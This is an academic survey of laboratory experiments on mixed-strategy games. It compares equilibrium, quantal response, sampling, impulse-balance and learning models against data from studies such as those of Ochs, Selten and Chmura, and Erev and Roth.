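| Row: Top | X, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row: Bottom | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The three versions had X equal to 1, 4 and 9. Column's payoffs are the same in all three, so in equilibrium Row plays Top half the time in each. Column plays Left with probability 1/(1 + X), or 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Sixteen people played each version for 56 to 64 rounds, in fixed roles against randomly drawn opponents. They chose a mixture of the two options instead of a single one. Ochs paid them in lottery tickets for a cash prize. In theory this removes the effect of risk aversion, because people who want the best chance of winning should value every ticket equally.

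When X was 1, players in both roles chose each option about half the time. As X rose, row players chose Top more often. In *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002) call this own-payoff effect the most common departure from equilibrium in games of this type.

McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber (2000) later used the same kind of game with money prizes in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games*. They ran eight sessions of 12 people, and each session played two of four games for 50 rounds. The table gives the prizes in pennies and the average of the session results.

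| Game | Row's prize at Top-Left | Row's prize at Bottom-Right | Column's prize | Equilibrium Top, Left | Observed Top, Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 10 | 0.50, 0.10 | 0.64, 0.23 |
| B | 90 | 10 | 40 | 0.50, 0.10 | 0.63, 0.25 |
| C | 360 | 40 | 40 | 0.50, 0.10 | 0.59, 0.26 |
| D | 40 | 10 | 10 | 0.50, 0.20 | 0.55, 0.33 |

Subjects in two sessions played both A and D. In both sessions, row players chose Top more often in A than in D, 64 percent against 46 in one and 68 against 64 in the other. Ochs found a difference in the same direction, though two sessions provide little evidence about its size.

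Both sides could also have earned more. At the observed averages in game A, row players earned about 21 pennies a round from Top and about 8 from Bottom, yet they chose Bottom more than a third of the time. Column players earned 6.4 pennies from Right and 3.6 from Left, but they chose Left more than twice as often as in equilibrium.

### Why noise alone does not fit

Quantal response equilibrium predicts an own-payoff effect like the one in the 800/200 game, and McKelvey and Palfrey showed in 1995 that it fits matching pennies data much better than the mixed equilibrium does. In Game A, however, column players chose the better option 77 percent of the time when the difference was about 3 pennies, while row players chose it only 64 percent of the time when the difference was 13 pennies. Under the logit rule, row players would have to be almost ten times as noisy as column players to explain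 these choices. A model with one level of noise for everybody therefore predicts too large an own-payoff effect, which is also what Goeree and colleagues found in the Ochs data.

Payoff size is another difficulty for the logit rule. Game C multiplies every prize in game A by four. This leaves the mixed equilibrium unchanged, but under the logit rule it has the same effect as making people four times as precise, so play should move closer to the equilibrium. The frequency of Top fell from 0.64 to 0.59, as predicted, but Left moved slightly further from its equilibrium value. McKelvey and colleagues concluded that the data gave little support to the predicted effect of payoff size. When they let people differ in how noisy they are, the model fit significantly better.

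Goeree and colleagues proposed risk aversion instead. In their model a prize of m is worth m^(1 − r) to a player, where r is zero for a risk-neutral player. They estimated r = 0.43 for the four games. At that value a prize of 90 is worth only about 3.5 times as much as a prize of 10, so Column has to play Left more often to keep Row indifferent. The equilibrium share of Left becomes 1/(1 + 3.5), or 0.22, in game A and 0.31 in game D. The observed shares were 0.23 and 0.33.

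Risk aversion can't explain Row's behavior, however. Column has only one size of prize, so Column is indifferent when Row mixes evenly, whatever either player's attitude to risk. Row's excess play of Top must therefore come from noise. With both risk aversion and noise, the model comes close to the observed averages in all four games. It also predicts almost no change between games B and C, where only Row's prizes grow.

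To separate the two ingredients, Goeree and colleagues designed a game in which each player has a safe option and a risky one.

| | Column: Left (safe) | Column: Right (risky) |
|---|---|---|
| Row: Top (safe) | 200, 160 | 160, 10 |
| Row: Bottom (risky) | 370, 200 | 10, 370 |

For risk-neutral players, the equilibrium probabilities of Top and Right are both 0.53. Noise in players' choices cannot push Right below one half. If it did, Bottom would pay Row more than Top, so Top would also be below one half. Right would then pay Column more than Left, and because noisy players choose the better option more than half the time, Right would be above one half, a contradiction. In the experiment, six groups of 10 to 12 people played ten rounds each. The average frequency of Right was 0.35, and Left was above one half in every group. Ten rounds leaves little time to learn, but the result is hard to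 reconcile with quantal response equilibrium unless something makes the safe option attractive in itself.

The estimates of r are similar, at 0.42 for the Ochs data, 0.43 for games A to D, and 0.44 for the safe and risky game. Participants in the safe and risky game also chose between pairs of lotteries with the same four prizes, and those choices gave a lower estimate of 0.31. The noise parameter differed by a factor of 15 between the experiments, which the study attributes to differences in payoff scales, subject pools and procedures.

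The Ochs estimate of r should have been about zero because the payoffs were lottery tickets, but it was the same as with money. Goeree and colleagues conclude that the tickets failed to remove risk aversion. Another possibility is that r partly measures something else, such as people giving large numbers less than proportional attention.

Quantal response equilibrium also assumes that people's beliefs about their opponents are correct, which cannot be tested with choice data alone. In an experiment on asymmetric matching pennies, players stated their beliefs as well as making choices. Both beliefs and choices were noisy, and both departed systematically from a model in which choices are noisy best replies and beliefs are noisy but right on average. The departures are consistent with players not valuing money in proportion to its amount, as Goeree and colleagues supposed, and with a player's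 role affecting how deeply that player thinks about the game.

### The case for minimax

In the games discussed so far, the sum of the payoffs varies from cell to cell. Von Neumann's theory is about constant-sum games, and the strongest laboratory evidence for it is the 2001 study by Binmore and colleagues. They had people play each game 150 times, far more than in most of the experiments above, and concluded that the theory predicts well. The extra rounds matter because the theory may describe only how people play after practice.

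Their evidence on two-by-two games is narrower than their conclusion, because only one of the games was a two-by-two game with a fully mixed equilibrium, as Selten and Chmura (2008) point out in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2-Games*. Each person also played seven games in a row, two of them for practice, so habits could carry over from one game to the next. It is also hard to judge how well a theory predicts without testing another theory on the same data. Levitt, List and Reiley (2009) note in *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field* that some predictions of equilibrium theory have had reasonable success outside the laboratory, where the usual examples come from professional sport.

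Much of the disagreement between studies seems to come from the choice of games. Erev, Roth and Slonim (2016), in *Minimax across a population of games*, drew payoffs at random and kept the first ten constant-sum games with a mixed equilibrium. The 360 participants each played one game for 500 rounds against the same opponent. Half knew the payoffs and saw their opponent's choices, and the other half did not. A statistical test rejected the minimax prediction in all ten games under both conditions, but with so many rounds such a test can reject a theory for a small deviation. Play deviated more from the equilibrium the further the equilibrium lay from an even mix, by roughly 0.8 for each unit of distance. An experimenter who picks games with an equilibrium near one half will therefore find that minimax predicts play well.

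The most lopsided of the ten games shows how the gap can be so large. Each number is the row player's chance of winning a fixed sum of about four cents.

| | Column: A | Column: B |
|---|---|---|
| Row: A | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Row: B | 0.20 | 0.87 |

In equilibrium the row player chooses A 98.5 percent of the time and the column player chooses A 20.6 percent of the time. Among people who knew the payoffs, the figures over the first 100 rounds were 79.8 and 63.3 percent. The row player's error of 19 points led to the column player's deviation of 43 points, which was not a gross error because A had become the better choice. The column player's two options are almost equally good when the row player nearly always picks A, but once the row player picks B a fifth of the time, the column player wins 37 percent of rounds with A and 24 percent with B.

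### Selten and Chmura's twelve games

Selten and Chmura collected enough data to test which of several theories best predicts average play. Their 864 players were students in Bonn, mostly of economics or law. They played in 108 groups of eight, and each group played one game for 200 rounds. After each round, players saw their opponent's choice and payoff. They could not take notes, and they earned about 24 euros on average.

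Twelve groups played each of the six constant-sum games, and six groups played each of the six paired games, which add the bonus described in the previous section. Selten and Chmura chose games with widely spread equilibria, mostly away from the center of the square, where every reasonable theory predicts an even split.

They compared five stationary concepts. Each specifies a pair of shares that would persist if play reached it, but not how play gets there. Two of the five were the mixed equilibrium and quantal response equilibrium. The other three are easiest to understand using the first of the twelve games.

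| | Column: Left | Column: Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row: Top | 10, 8 | 0, 18 |
| Row: Bottom | 9, 9 | 10, 8 |

A row player who chooses Top gains 1 point against Left and loses 10 against Right. A column player who chooses Left gains 1 point against Bottom and loses 10 against Top. Let p be the share of Top and q the share of Left. The mixed equilibrium is p = 1/11 and q = 10/11.

**Action-sampling equilibrium** assumes that each player remembers seven choices by people on the other side and plays the best reply to them. If a row player remembers six Lefts and one Right, Top would have earned 60 points over the seven rounds and Bottom 64, so the row player chooses Top only after seven Lefts. A column player chooses Left only after seven Bottoms. If p is the probability of Top and q is the probability of Left, then p = q⁷ and q = (1 − p)⁷. These equations have one solution, with p about 0.057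 and q about 0.664. Selten chose seven because of a well-known estimate of how many items people can hold in short-term memory, and it also fit the data better than any other sample size from two to ten.

Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein proposed **payoff-sampling equilibrium** in 1998. Players need no knowledge of the opponent's choices. Each player remembers six payoffs from each option, the sample size that fit best, and picks the option with the larger total. Six Tops earn 60 points if all met Left and at most 50 otherwise, while six Bottoms earn between 54 and 60. Apart from rare ties, a row player therefore chooses Top only if all six remembered Tops met Left, and a column player chooses Left only if all six remembered Rights met Bottom. The solution is p = 0.071 and q = 0.645.

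**Impulse balance equilibrium** is based on Selten's learning direction theory rather than on best replies. According to that theory, people look back at the last round and lean toward the other option if it would have earned more. An impulse is the amount forgone. At equilibrium, the impulses that push a player from one option to the other equal, on average, those that push the player back.

Losses count double, relative to the payoff that a player could have guaranteed with a single option. Bottom guarantees a row player 9, so Selten and Chmura halve whatever a row player earns above 9, which turns 10 into 9.5. A row player who chose Top and met Right then has an impulse of 9.5 toward Bottom, and one who chose Bottom and met Left has an impulse of 0.5 toward Top. A column player can guarantee 8, so 18 becomes 13 and 9 becomes 8.5. The impulses are 5 toward Right after Left met Top, and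 0.5 toward Left after Right met Bottom. Balance requires

9.5 p(1 − q) = 0.5 (1 − p)q

5 pq = 0.5 (1 − p)(1 − q)

The solution is p = 0.068 and q = 0.580. The table compares the predictions with the average of the 12 groups. The value for quantal response equilibrium uses the noise parameter that Selten and Chmura estimated from all 12 games.

| | Share of Top | Share of Left |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed equilibrium | 0.091 | 0.909 |
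| Quantal response equilibrium, as estimated in 2008 | 0.070 | 0.882 |
| Action-sampling equilibrium | 0.057 | 0.664 |
| Payoff-sampling equilibrium | 0.071 | 0.645 |
| Impulse balance equilibrium | 0.068 | 0.580 |
| Observed average | 0.079 | 0.690 |

Row players came close to every prediction. Column players chose Right, the option with the prize of 18, more than three times as often as in the mixed equilibrium. The equilibrium predicted their choices badly, but it was close to right that they had nothing to gain by changing them. With Top played at a frequency of 0.079, Left earned them 8.92 points a round and Right 8.79. A column player who always chose Left would have gained about 0.04 points a round, or 13 euro cents over the whole session.

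The partner game has the same mixed equilibrium, but average play was 0.141 for Top and 0.564 for Left. The mixed equilibrium, quantal response equilibrium and action-sampling equilibrium give identical predictions for both games in a pair, so none of them can explain the change. Payoff-sampling equilibrium predicts the wrong direction of change for both players. Impulse balance equilibrium correctly predicts more Top, but it also predicts more Left, which was played less.

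### The ranking and its correction

Selten and Chmura scored each theory by the squared distance between its prediction and each group's average play, averaged within each game and then across games. Impulse balance equilibrium fit best, followed by payoff sampling, action sampling, quantal response equilibrium and, last, the mixed equilibrium. The differences among the first three were small and partly due to chance. Their main result in the 2008 article was that all three clearly outperformed the two established theories, quantal response equilibrium and the mixed equilibrium.

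*Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games* (Brunner, Camerer and Goeree, 2011), a comment on the article, reanalyzed the data and corrected several errors, which showed that part of the original result was wrong. It found that the mixed equilibrium still fits worst by a clear margin and that the other four theories do about equally well.

The fit of quantal response equilibrium depends heavily on its noise parameter. Selten and Chmura's estimate of 8.84, which is not the best-fitting value, implies such precise choices that the prediction nearly matches the mixed equilibrium. Setting the parameter to 1 moves the prediction for the first game to 0.043 for Top and 0.627 for Left, much closer to what people did. Using the averages that Selten and Chmura published for all twelve games, the same change reduces the mean squared distance between predicted and observed averages from about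 0.021 to 0.005. The distance is 0.025 for the mixed equilibrium, 0.006 for action sampling, and about 0.004 each for payoff sampling and impulse balance.

The dispute continued over smaller differences. Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011) accepted the corrections in their reply, *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2 Games*, and reran the comparison with a different statistical test. The two sampling theories still did better than quantal response equilibrium over all the games. Impulse balance did better than quantal response equilibrium only in the games without a constant sum, and the test could not distinguish the two over all games. Given these results, "about equally well" is a fair summary of the four theories, with a slight edge for the sampling theories.

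They also disagreed about why impulse balance works. Brunner and colleagues suspected that it works because it counts losses double. They tested the theories on other experiments, including the safe and risky game, where impulse balance did much better than the rest. When they gave the other theories the same double weight, quantal response equilibrium and the two sampling theories came out slightly ahead. Selten and colleagues answered that this holds for the safe and risky game but does not generalize. In the Bonn data, double weight on losses makes the sampling theories fit worse and makes no significant difference overall for quantal response equilibrium. Whether double weighting helps may depend on whether a game offers an obviously safe option, as Goeree and colleagues' game was designed to do.

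The two groups also disagreed about free parameters. Impulse balance has none, while quantal response equilibrium has a noise parameter and the sampling theories have sample sizes. Brunner and colleagues thought that a theory without parameters is less suitable for applied work. Selten and colleagues thought it more suitable, because its predictions are fixed before anyone sees the data. Across the data sets in the comment, the re-estimated noise parameter ranged from 0 to 3.62, and the sample size for action sampling ranged from 1 to 12. A parameter that has to change this much between very simple games can't be used to predict play in a new one. Selten and Chmura had also noted that fitting the noise separately to each game uses one free number to predict only two.

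### What an average can show about moving play

None of the five concepts requires players to have stopped changing their behavior. Selten and Chmura want to predict only the overall frequencies, and they write that players are presumably learning in complicated ways that differ from person to person. Even this limited aim requires the averages to have become fairly stable.

Selten and Chmura split the 200 rounds in half to check whether play had settled. Four of the five concepts fit the second hundred rounds better than the first, and impulse balance fit both equally well. In eleven of the twelve games, the first-half average lay outside the area enclosed by the five predictions. In the second half, four of these averages moved inside it and the other seven moved closer. The gaps between groups playing the same game did not shrink. Selten and Chmura could not tell whether play had reached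 a stable distribution, though they thought it had come near one.

Average play can be stable even if play never settles at that average. Suppose that in the first game the share of Left alternates between 0.50 and 0.88, averaging 0.69, and that row players base each choice on seven recent observations. They would choose Top about 1 percent of the time when Left is at 0.50 and 41 percent of the time when it is at 0.88, or 21 percent on average. If Left stayed at 0.69, they would choose Top 7 percent of the time. Action-sampling equilibrium describes only the case where the shares stay constant, unless people sample from the whole history of play rather than only its latest part.

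The same caution applies to the evidence against the other rules. The Bonn averages are evidence against replicator dynamics in continuous time, under which average play would equal the mixed equilibrium. They are weaker evidence against replicator dynamics played in rounds, because large steps can shift the average away from it when prizes are unequal.

How long play takes to settle may also depend on the game. In an experiment on a sequential-move game, published in 2025, an impulse-based model matched people's choices over the first 50 rounds more closely than reinforcement learning did. By the end of sessions of up to 250 rounds, play seemed to have settled on a non-equilibrium distribution that favored efficient outcomes.

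## What do individual players respond to from round to round?

In the Bonn games, action-sampling and payoff-sampling equilibrium predicted average play about equally well, although action-sampling assumes that people respond to opponents' past choices and payoff-sampling assumes that they compare their own past payoffs. Session averages do little to distinguish these ideas, so economists also study each person's sequence of choices.

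Mookherjee and Sopher (1994), in *Learning Behavior in an Experimental Matching Pennies Game*, had two groups of ten pairs play matching pennies repeatedly. Only one group received information about the opponent's past choices and payoffs. In the uninformed group, players' past experience with each option affected what they chose next. In the informed group, choices came considerably closer to independent draws with the same probabilities in every round.

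In *Learning and Decision Costs in Experimental Constant Sum Games*, Mookherjee and Sopher (1997) report that they could not reject the equilibrium prediction for fully informed players in this experiment, either for how often players made each choice or for how they chose. Some papers written since the experiment nevertheless cite it as a case in which play failed to reach equilibrium.

Despite that result, informed players may still have reacted to past rounds. A player who sees the opponent's record can exploit any pattern in it, so when both players have that information, each has more reason to avoid patterns, and their reactions may be hard to detect. With only ten pairs in each group, weak reactions would also be easy to miss.

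### Two learning rules and a hybrid

Reinforcement learning needs only a player's own results. In the version that Chmura, Goerg and Selten (2012), in *Learning in experimental 2 × 2 games*, tested, each player keeps a running total B for each option. If the player chose option i in round t and earned π(t), then

B_i(t + 1) = B_i(t) + π(t)

and the total for the other option stays the same. The player chooses option i with probability B_i/(B_1 + B_2).

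Weighted fictitious play, a form of belief learning, differs from ordinary fictitious play in giving less weight to the opponent's older choices. Let I(t) be 1 if the opponent chose Left in round t and 0 otherwise. The forecast probability of Left is

b(t + 1) = [I(t) + γI(t − 1) + γ²I(t − 2) + …]/[1 + γ + γ² + …]

with both sums running back to the first round. If γ = 1, every past round counts equally, as in Brown's original fictitious play. If γ = 0, the player expects the opponent to repeat the last choice, which economists call the Cournot rule. In either case the player then picks the better reply to the forecast, or picks it with high probability if the model includes noise.

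The two rules can give different results within three rounds of the 800/200 game. Suppose a row player starts with a total of 200 for each option and play goes as follows.

| Round | Choices (Row, Column) | Row earns | Other option would have earned | Reinforcement: next chance of Top | Fictitious play: forecast of Left | Expected payoff of Top and Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bottom, Right | 200 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 and 200 |
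| 2 | Top, Right | 0 | 200 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 and 200 |
| 3 | Bottom, Left | 0 | 800 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 267 and 133 |

After two rounds, both rules favor Bottom. In round 3 the row player misses a prize of 800. The reinforcement learner earned nothing that round, so its totals for Top and Bottom stay at 200 and 400, and it remains twice as likely to choose Bottom. The fictitious player now expects Left a third of the time and switches to Top. With γ = 0.5 it would expect Left with probability 0.57, which would favor Top more strongly.

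In 1999 Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho combined the two rules in *Experience-weighted attraction learning in normal form games* (1999), usually shortened to EWA. Each option has an attraction A, which depends on what the option paid and on what it would have paid:

N(t) = ρN(t − 1) + 1

A_i(t) = [φN(t − 1)A_i(t − 1) + w_i π_i(t)]/N(t)

π_i(t) is the payoff that option i earned or would have earned against the opponent's actual choice. The weight w_i is 1 for the option the player chose and δ for the other one. N measures accumulated experience, φ determines how fast old attractions fade, and ρ determines how fast old experience fades. The logit rule then turns attractions into choice probabilities.

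If δ = 1 and ρ = φ, the attractions are the expected payoffs of weighted fictitious play with γ = φ, apart from the effect of the starting values. If δ = 0, ρ = 0, φ = 1 and N starts at 1, they are running totals of the player's own earnings. In the three rounds above, with ρ = 0, φ = 1 and both attractions starting at zero, Top ends with 800δ and Bottom with 200 + 200δ, so Top is ahead when δ is above one third. The rules therefore differ in how much weight they assume people give to payoffs they missed.

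Critics said that EWA had too many parameters. In response, Ho, Camerer and Chong's *Self-tuning experience weighted attraction learning in games* presents a version with only one to estimate, the precision of the logit rule. In two-by-two games with a mixed equilibrium, this version gives half weight to the payoff from the action not chosen if it was at least as large as the payoff received, and no weight otherwise. It also discounts the past more heavily when opponents' recent choices differ from their long-run record.

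### Own earnings against forecasts

Mookherjee and Sopher compared these two kinds of learning in their 1997 paper. They avoided two-by-two games because they wanted games in which people depart from equilibrium. Their subjects, master's students in economics in Delhi, played constant-sum games with four or six options against the same anonymous opponent for 40 rounds. A win paid 5 rupees in some sessions and 10 in others. Players earned about 150 rupees on average, at a time when a month's room and board in a student dormitory cost about 600. They marked their choices on paper and waited three to five minutes between rounds, with a record of past play in front of them.

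For each round, Mookherjee and Sopher calculated what each option had earned the player on average and what it would be expected to earn given how often the opponent had made each choice. They estimated how well each measure predicted the player's next choice. Lower numbers in the table mean a better fit after a penalty for extra parameters.

| Game and prize | Row players: own earnings | Row players: forecasts | Column players: own earnings | Column players: forecasts |
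|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 options, 5 rupees | 2.312 | 2.297 | 2.178 | 2.300 |
| 4 options, 10 rupees | 2.426 | 2.434 | 2.384 | 2.436 |
| 6 options, 5 rupees | 2.892 | 2.828 | 2.679 | 2.83 |
| 6 options, 10 rupees | 2.941 | 2.986 | 3.07 | 3.19 |

Own earnings fit the choices of six of the eight sets of players better than forecasts do. Mookherjee and Sopher mention only one exception, the row players in the first game, but by their figures forecasts also fit better for the row players in the six-option game with the smaller prize. Some of the differences are small.

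The signs of the estimates are stronger evidence. If people best-respond to forecasts, they should choose an option more often when its expected payoff rises. For seven of the eight sets of players, the estimates implied that they chose at least one option less often when its expected payoff rose. The estimates for players' own earnings never implied such a reversal.

Each game also contained an option that could never do better than one of the others and sometimes did worse. A person who forecasts the opponent's play would choose it only by mistake, while a reinforcement learner may have to try it to learn that it is worse. People chose it mostly in early rounds and then gave it up. In both roles and both games, they also chose it more often when the prize was 10 rupees than when it was 5, whereas careless mistakes would become less common with a larger prize.

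Averages over many rounds predicted play better than averages over the last five rounds or reactions to the last round alone. But the estimates varied a lot between games, and between the first and second halves of the same game. The study is therefore good evidence that people in these games relied on their own results, but it does not provide a formula that would predict play in another game.

### Asking players what they expect

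Belief learning might fail such tests because people form beliefs differently from the way the model assumes. Nyarko and Schotter (2002) checked this in *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs* by asking players for their beliefs. Each player chose Green or Red. Player 1 earned 6 points if both chose Green, 5 if both chose Red and 3 otherwise, and Player 2 earned 8 points minus Player 1's earnings. In equilibrium each player chooses Green 40 percent of the time.

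Before each of 60 rounds, players wrote down the probability that the opponent would choose each color. They began with 10 cents for the forecast and lost 10 cents times the square of the probability they had placed on the color that the opponent did not choose. Suppose a player believes that Red has probability p but reports r. The expected loss is proportional to

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²

which is smallest at r = p, so a player who wants the highest average payment should report honestly. Nyarko and Schotter kept the payments for forecasts small, at most $6 over the session, so that players would not sacrifice the game itself to become predictable.

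In the main treatment, 28 people played in fixed pairs. Their choices were best replies to their stated beliefs almost 75 percent of the time, but to beliefs calculated by fictitious play or the Cournot rule only about 55 percent of the time. Random choice would have produced 50 percent. Stated beliefs varied widely from round to round, while fictitious-play forecasts change little after many rounds. A model using stated beliefs also predicted choices better than reinforcement learning and EWA did. Nyarko and Schotter reached the same conclusion in a companion paper, *Comparing Learning Models With Ideal Micro Experimental Data Sets*.

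However, players' own forecasts were no more accurate than those of fictitious play, which simply counts past choices. They were slightly less accurate by the measure used to pay players, though Nyarko and Schotter found other reasonable measures by which they were more accurate. Players still acted on their own forecasts.

The comparison also favors the stated-belief model, which uses the belief each player reports in every round, just before the choice it has to predict, while the other models use only past choices and payoffs. Some players may even have decided on a move first and then reported a belief that justified it. The result is good evidence that people act on expectations, but it doesn't show how they form them. Predicting play without asking players for their beliefs would require a theory of why those beliefs change so much.

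Asking players for their beliefs may also change how they play. Nyarko and Schotter ran a version without the forecasts and saw no important difference. Rutström and Wilcox (2008), in *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*, found that asking can alter the path of play in a repeated asymmetric matching pennies game, and that it makes belief-learning models fit better. The effect appeared only among players whose own possible payoffs were strongly asymmetric. The two findings are compatible, since the payoffs in Nyarko and Schotter's game ran only from 2 to 6. Beliefs collected in games with one large prize, such as the 800/200 game, should be interpreted more cautiously.

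### Contests across many games

A learning model can succeed in one game because its parameters happen to suit that game. To address this, *Predicting How People Play Games* (Erev and Roth, 1998) combined a new experiment with every existing one the researchers could find that had at least 100 rounds of a game whose only equilibrium is mixed. They simulated each experiment with parameters estimated from the others. A one-parameter reinforcement model robustly outperformed the equilibrium prediction, and it improved further when the simulated players gradually forgot old results.

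But equilibrium predictions were much less accurate in some experimenters' games than in others', so Erev, Roth and colleagues (2007) drew games at random for *Learning and equilibrium as useful approximations*. They used the ten random constant-sum games from the previous section and 30 more, and fixed pairs played each game for 500 rounds. The researchers estimated the learning models' parameters on one set of games and tested the models on the other.

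Erev and colleagues scored each model by how many pairs one would have to watch playing a game to predict a new pair as well as the model does. If the standard deviation across pairs is s, the average of n earlier pairs predicts a new pair with an expected squared error of s² + s²/n. A model whose prediction is a distance d from the true average has an expected squared error of s² + d². The two errors are equal when n = s²/d², which they call the model's equivalent number of observations.

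For the first 100 rounds, the number was below 1 for the mixed equilibrium and just over 37 for the best reinforcement models, so those models' typical error was only about a sixth of the ordinary difference between pairs. For the last 100 rounds, it rose to between 1 and 2 for the mixed equilibrium and was above 10 for every other model. A variant of fictitious play and the impulse balance equilibrium had both overtaken reinforcement learning by then. The ranking of learning models may therefore depend on how much experience the players have.

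Chmura and colleagues ran a similar contest on the choices of Selten and Chmura's 864 players. They separated two tasks that a good model should perform: generating realistic play when simulated players react only to one another, and predicting a real person's next choice from that person's history.

Their four models were reinforcement learning, self-tuning EWA and learning versions of two theories from the previous section. Action-sampling learning applies the action-sampling rule in each round to the choices a player has seen so far. Impulse-matching learning keeps a running total for each option. After each round, it counts losses double, as before, then adds the difference between the two options' payoffs to the total of whichever would have paid more. The player then chooses in proportion to these totals. The table gives the simulated averages for the first of the twelve games, in which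 real players chose Top with frequency 0.079 and Left with frequency 0.690.

| Model | Simulated Top, Left in the first game | Rank in predicting individuals, all games | Players whom it described best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse matching | 0.063, 0.574 | 2 | 23% |
| Action sampling | 0.095, 0.710 | 4 | About 8% |
| Reinforcement | 0.121, 0.345 | 3 | About 8% |
| Self-tuning EWA | 0.499, 0.499 | 1 | 47% |

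Impulse matching and action sampling came closest to average play over the twelve games. Self-tuning EWA predicted individual play best, but its simulated groups divided almost evenly between the options in every game, and their squared distance from the observed averages was 18 times that of impulse matching.

Chmura and colleagues suggest that simulated EWA players respond to an inaccurate history and so create another inaccurate history for each other. The half weight on missed payoffs probably contributes to this. In the first game, a column player who chooses Right against Bottom earns 8 and misses 9. EWA credits Right with 8 and Left with only 4.5, so the player tends to stay with Right although Left was the better reply. A player who starts with Left against Bottom also tends to stay there. If players make their first choices at random with equal odds, the group can stay near an even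 split. The same tendency to repeat choices helps EWA predict real players, because they often repeat their choices and the model starts from what each has actually done.

### How often people repeat themselves

Players in the Bonn games repeated their previous choice 74 percent of the time, more often than if they had chosen independently each round. A player who chooses independently and picks the first option with probability p repeats with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is one half when p is one half and higher otherwise. At the average frequencies in the twelve games, this formula gives about 60 percent.

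Some of this extra repetition may not be a reaction to past rounds. If half of the players choose Top 80 percent of the time and the other half 20 percent, regardless of what happened before, the group average is one half, but each player repeats their previous choice 68 percent of the time. Stable differences between players therefore look like a habit of repeating in group data.

People who try to imitate a coin usually make the opposite mistake and switch too often, because a long run of heads does not look random to them. A fixed opponent can exploit either habit. In the coin game, an opponent who always expected a repeat would win 74 percent of rounds against someone who repeated that often. The Bonn players had less reason to hide their habits, because their opponents kept changing and no one could follow another player's record.

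Players' choices can also depend on past rounds when their average frequencies are close to the predicted ones. Barry O'Neill reported in 1987 that 25 pairs, who each played a constant-sum game 105 times, came close to the mixed equilibrium. James Brown and Robert Rosenthal reanalyzed the choices in 1990, rejected the equilibrium statistically and found that successive choices were not independent. O'Neill replied that a theory can be inexact and still be close. This is a reasonable defense of the predicted averages, but a theory of individual play also has to account for the sequence of choices.

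Repetition changes how to read the scores in Chmura and colleagues' contest. They gave a model 1 − 2(1 − p)² points for each round, where p is the probability the model assigned to the player's choice. A model scores 1 for a certain and correct prediction, −1 for a certain and wrong one, and 0.5 for giving both choices equal probability. The table combines their published scores with scores calculated from the frequencies above.

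| Forecast for each round | Mean score |
|---|---|
| The player will certainly repeat | 0.48 |
| Both options are equally likely | 0.50 |
| Each option has its average frequency in that game | About 0.60 |
| The player will repeat with probability 0.74 | About 0.615 |
| Self-tuning EWA with no fitted parameter | 0.624 |
| Self-tuning EWA with one fitted parameter | 0.637 |

Self-tuning EWA scores only about 0.02 better than a forecaster who knows nothing about the payoffs and expects 74 percent of choices to repeat. It scores the same as a forecaster who gives each choice a player actually makes a probability of 57 percent. The model predicts better than its rivals but leaves most of what a person does in a given round unexplained.

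The scoring method can also change which prediction rule ranks first. An earlier draft of the study, *Learning in experimental 2 x 2 games* (Chmura, Goerg and Selten, 2008), reported that the rule "repeat your last choice" beat every learning model by a wide margin. In the 2012 version, the rule finished last. The draft printed the same scoring formula, which gives the rule only 0.48 if people repeat 74 percent of the time. The draft's ranking is hard to reconcile with that formula and would make more sense if the rule had received credit for correct predictions and no penalty for wrong ones.

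### Why the contests are hard to settle

Reinforcement and belief learning often predict the same choices. Suppose that column players in the 800/200 game choose Left a fifth of the time, whatever Row does. As the rounds accumulate, a row player's average earnings from Top approach 160, and so does the payoff of Top calculated from the opponent's past choices. Reinforcement and belief learners therefore end up comparing nearly identical numbers. Both also find that Top and Bottom pay about the same, so they have little reason to favor either. The evidence that can separate the theories comes mainly from early rounds and runs of luck.

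In 2001 Timothy Salmon simulated players who followed a known learning rule and checked whether the usual statistical methods could identify it. They often could not, partly because different rules generate similar play. A good fit to real choices is therefore weak evidence that people follow the fitted rule. Testing a model's predictions on new games, as Erev and colleagues did, guards against fitting noise but cannot distinguish models that make the same prediction.

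Differences between people can also look like learning. Suppose players in the coin game face opponents who choose each option half the time. Half of the players choose heads 80 percent of the time, the other half choose it 20 percent of the time, and nobody ever changes. After 100 rounds at one point per win, a typical player of the first kind has earned about 40 points from heads and 10 from tails. A reinforcement model that uses running totals therefore predicts that this player will choose heads 80 percent of the time, which is exactly right even though the player has learned nothing. Average earnings per choice do not create this false appearance of learning, because heads and tails each earn half a point on average for both kinds of player.

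Mookherjee and Sopher used such averages in 1997 and found no significant effect of separate terms for each player. This objection therefore applies less to their evidence for reinforcement learning than it would to evidence from a model based on totals. In the Bonn games, no model was the best description of even half of the players. Chmura and colleagues themselves warn that such shares depend on which models are compared, since adding a model similar to the best one would split the players it describes best between the two.

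The best parameters also depend on whether the model is predicting average play or individual play. In action-sampling learning, samples of twelve past choices reproduced average play most closely, while samples of six predicted individuals best. A model that described memory correctly should need only one sample size, so neither number is a reliable estimate of how much people remember.

### Playing against a computer

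When two people play, each player's choices can affect the other's later choices. If Row chooses Top more often after Column plays Left, Row may be responding to Column, or the cause may be a pattern in Column's play that began as a response to Row. Experimenters can avoid this problem by replacing one player with a computer program that follows a fixed rule and does not react to the other player. They then know the best reply in every round.

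In the 800/200 game, for example, if a program chose Left half the time, Top would earn 400 points on average and Bottom 100. A person who noticed this should always choose Top. Someone who only moved from 50 to 70 percent Top would raise their average from 250 to 310 points a round, which is still 90 less than they would earn by always choosing Top.

Alcocer Argüello (2016), in *Three Essays on Mixed Strategies*, introduced computer players into asymmetric matching pennies. Alcocer Argüello first had participants play several versions of the game to identify those who mixed close to half and half whatever the payoffs, and called these players naive. Two weeks later, the naive and the other participants played separately in populations with varying proportions of computer players, whose choices departed from the equilibrium by changing amounts.

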